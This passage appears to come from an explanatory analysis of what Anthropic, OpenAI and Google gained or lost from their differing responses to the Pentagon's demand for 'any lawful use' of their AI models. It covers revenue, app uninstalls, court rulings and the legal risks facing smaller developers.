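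Anthropic's sales kept growing through all this. The company reported annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April. The government cited reports of the company's growth as proof that the designation had done no real harm.

Lin rightly gave that argument little weight, because by then her injunction had stopped most of what Anthropic feared. Businesses were also buying Claude to write software long before February, and sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. It would also be wrong to credit the growth to the refusal. Publicity may have won Anthropic some customers, but monthly totals can't show how many, or how many others stayed away.

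The same caution applies to Anthropic's later successes. In October, the company reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which had removed it from its contracts in February. This suggests that civilian agencies can buy Claude again, but it doesn't lift the Department's ban. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, so investors were willing to own a company that the Pentagon still called a risk, though nobody knows how much they would have paid without that label.

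Refusing also brought Anthropic allies. The docket of the Washington case lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil-liberties groups and investors. Before the ruling, the government seems to have received only one supporting brief, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters did not change the outcome in Washington, and a less famous supplier would have struggled to attract them.

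### What OpenAI and Google paid

OpenAI lost some customers as soon as it signed. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

This figure is independent, but even a rise of 295% may involve only a tiny share of an app's users. If 1,000 people delete an app on an ordinary day, such a rise means that 3,950 delete it the next. Some people who deleted the ChatGPT app may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstalled the app a week later. Given the timing, the Pentagon deal probably caused most of the jump, but the figure doesn't show how much money OpenAI lost.

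After the criticism, OpenAI also had to amend its contract within days, and its hardware chief, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal.

Google signed two months later, when there was less public attention, and the visible harm to the company seems to have been mostly internal. Like OpenAI, it faced the employees' letter and then departures, including Turner's. Losing a few researchers may hurt an AI laboratory more than their number suggests, because rivals compete hard for them. But neither company appears to have lost enough people to slow its work, and people often resign for several reasons.

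The direct payment for accepting was small. In 2025, OpenAI and Google each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, OpenAI in June and Google in July. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion that year, so even $100 million a year would be 0.025% of its revenue. The value of the later classified agreements is secret, and they may lead to much larger orders. But if the money was this small, both companies may have cared more about future work, influence in Washington or avoiding what had happened to Anthropic.

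### What the next company would learn

If the Department asks a smaller developer next year to accept any lawful use, and the developer wants to keep its model from profiling Americans, it should expect to lose the contract. Lin's orders would not have saved Anthropic's contract either, since they leave the Department free to buy elsewhere as long as it does so lawfully. Under the June memorandum, other agencies may also have to end their contracts with the smaller developer.

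The developer has less reason to fear losing its private customers. The government has conceded that Hegseth could not order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and another secretary who tried would probably lose quickly in court. The attempt could still frighten customers for a few weeks before a judge blocked it.

A secretary who wanted to punish the developer lawfully would now use FASCSA rather than section 3252. Any challenge would go to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling binds future panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Under FASCSA, the developer could also lose its work as a subcontractor, including sales to companies that use its model in a product for the Department.

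A company might not be safe even if it signs. OpenAI says it accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept control of software that can block requests. If limiting what a product does, for whatever reason, counts as manipulating it, the Department could make a similar case against OpenAI the first time one of its classifiers stopped something a commander wanted. The Department has shown no sign of doing so, and OpenAI could point to the contract. But because of the September ruling, the Department has a new threat to use in any argument over those classifiers.

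The ruling may also push developers towards weaker limits. Katsas stressed that Anthropic could enforce its terms through training. A developer could better answer that point by writing its limits into the contract and delivering a model trained to refuse nothing, but it would then have to trust the Department to follow the contract.

Speaking out is also a gamble. Anthropic won in California largely because it had criticised the government in public and officials had said they resented it. A company that refuses in private would have a weaker claim of retaliation, but officials would also have less reason to resent it.

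Court delays may hurt small companies most. Anthropic waited four weeks for an injunction and six months for a judgment, and it had the revenue to pay its lawyers and reassure its customers in the meantime. A start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors might run out of money before it won.
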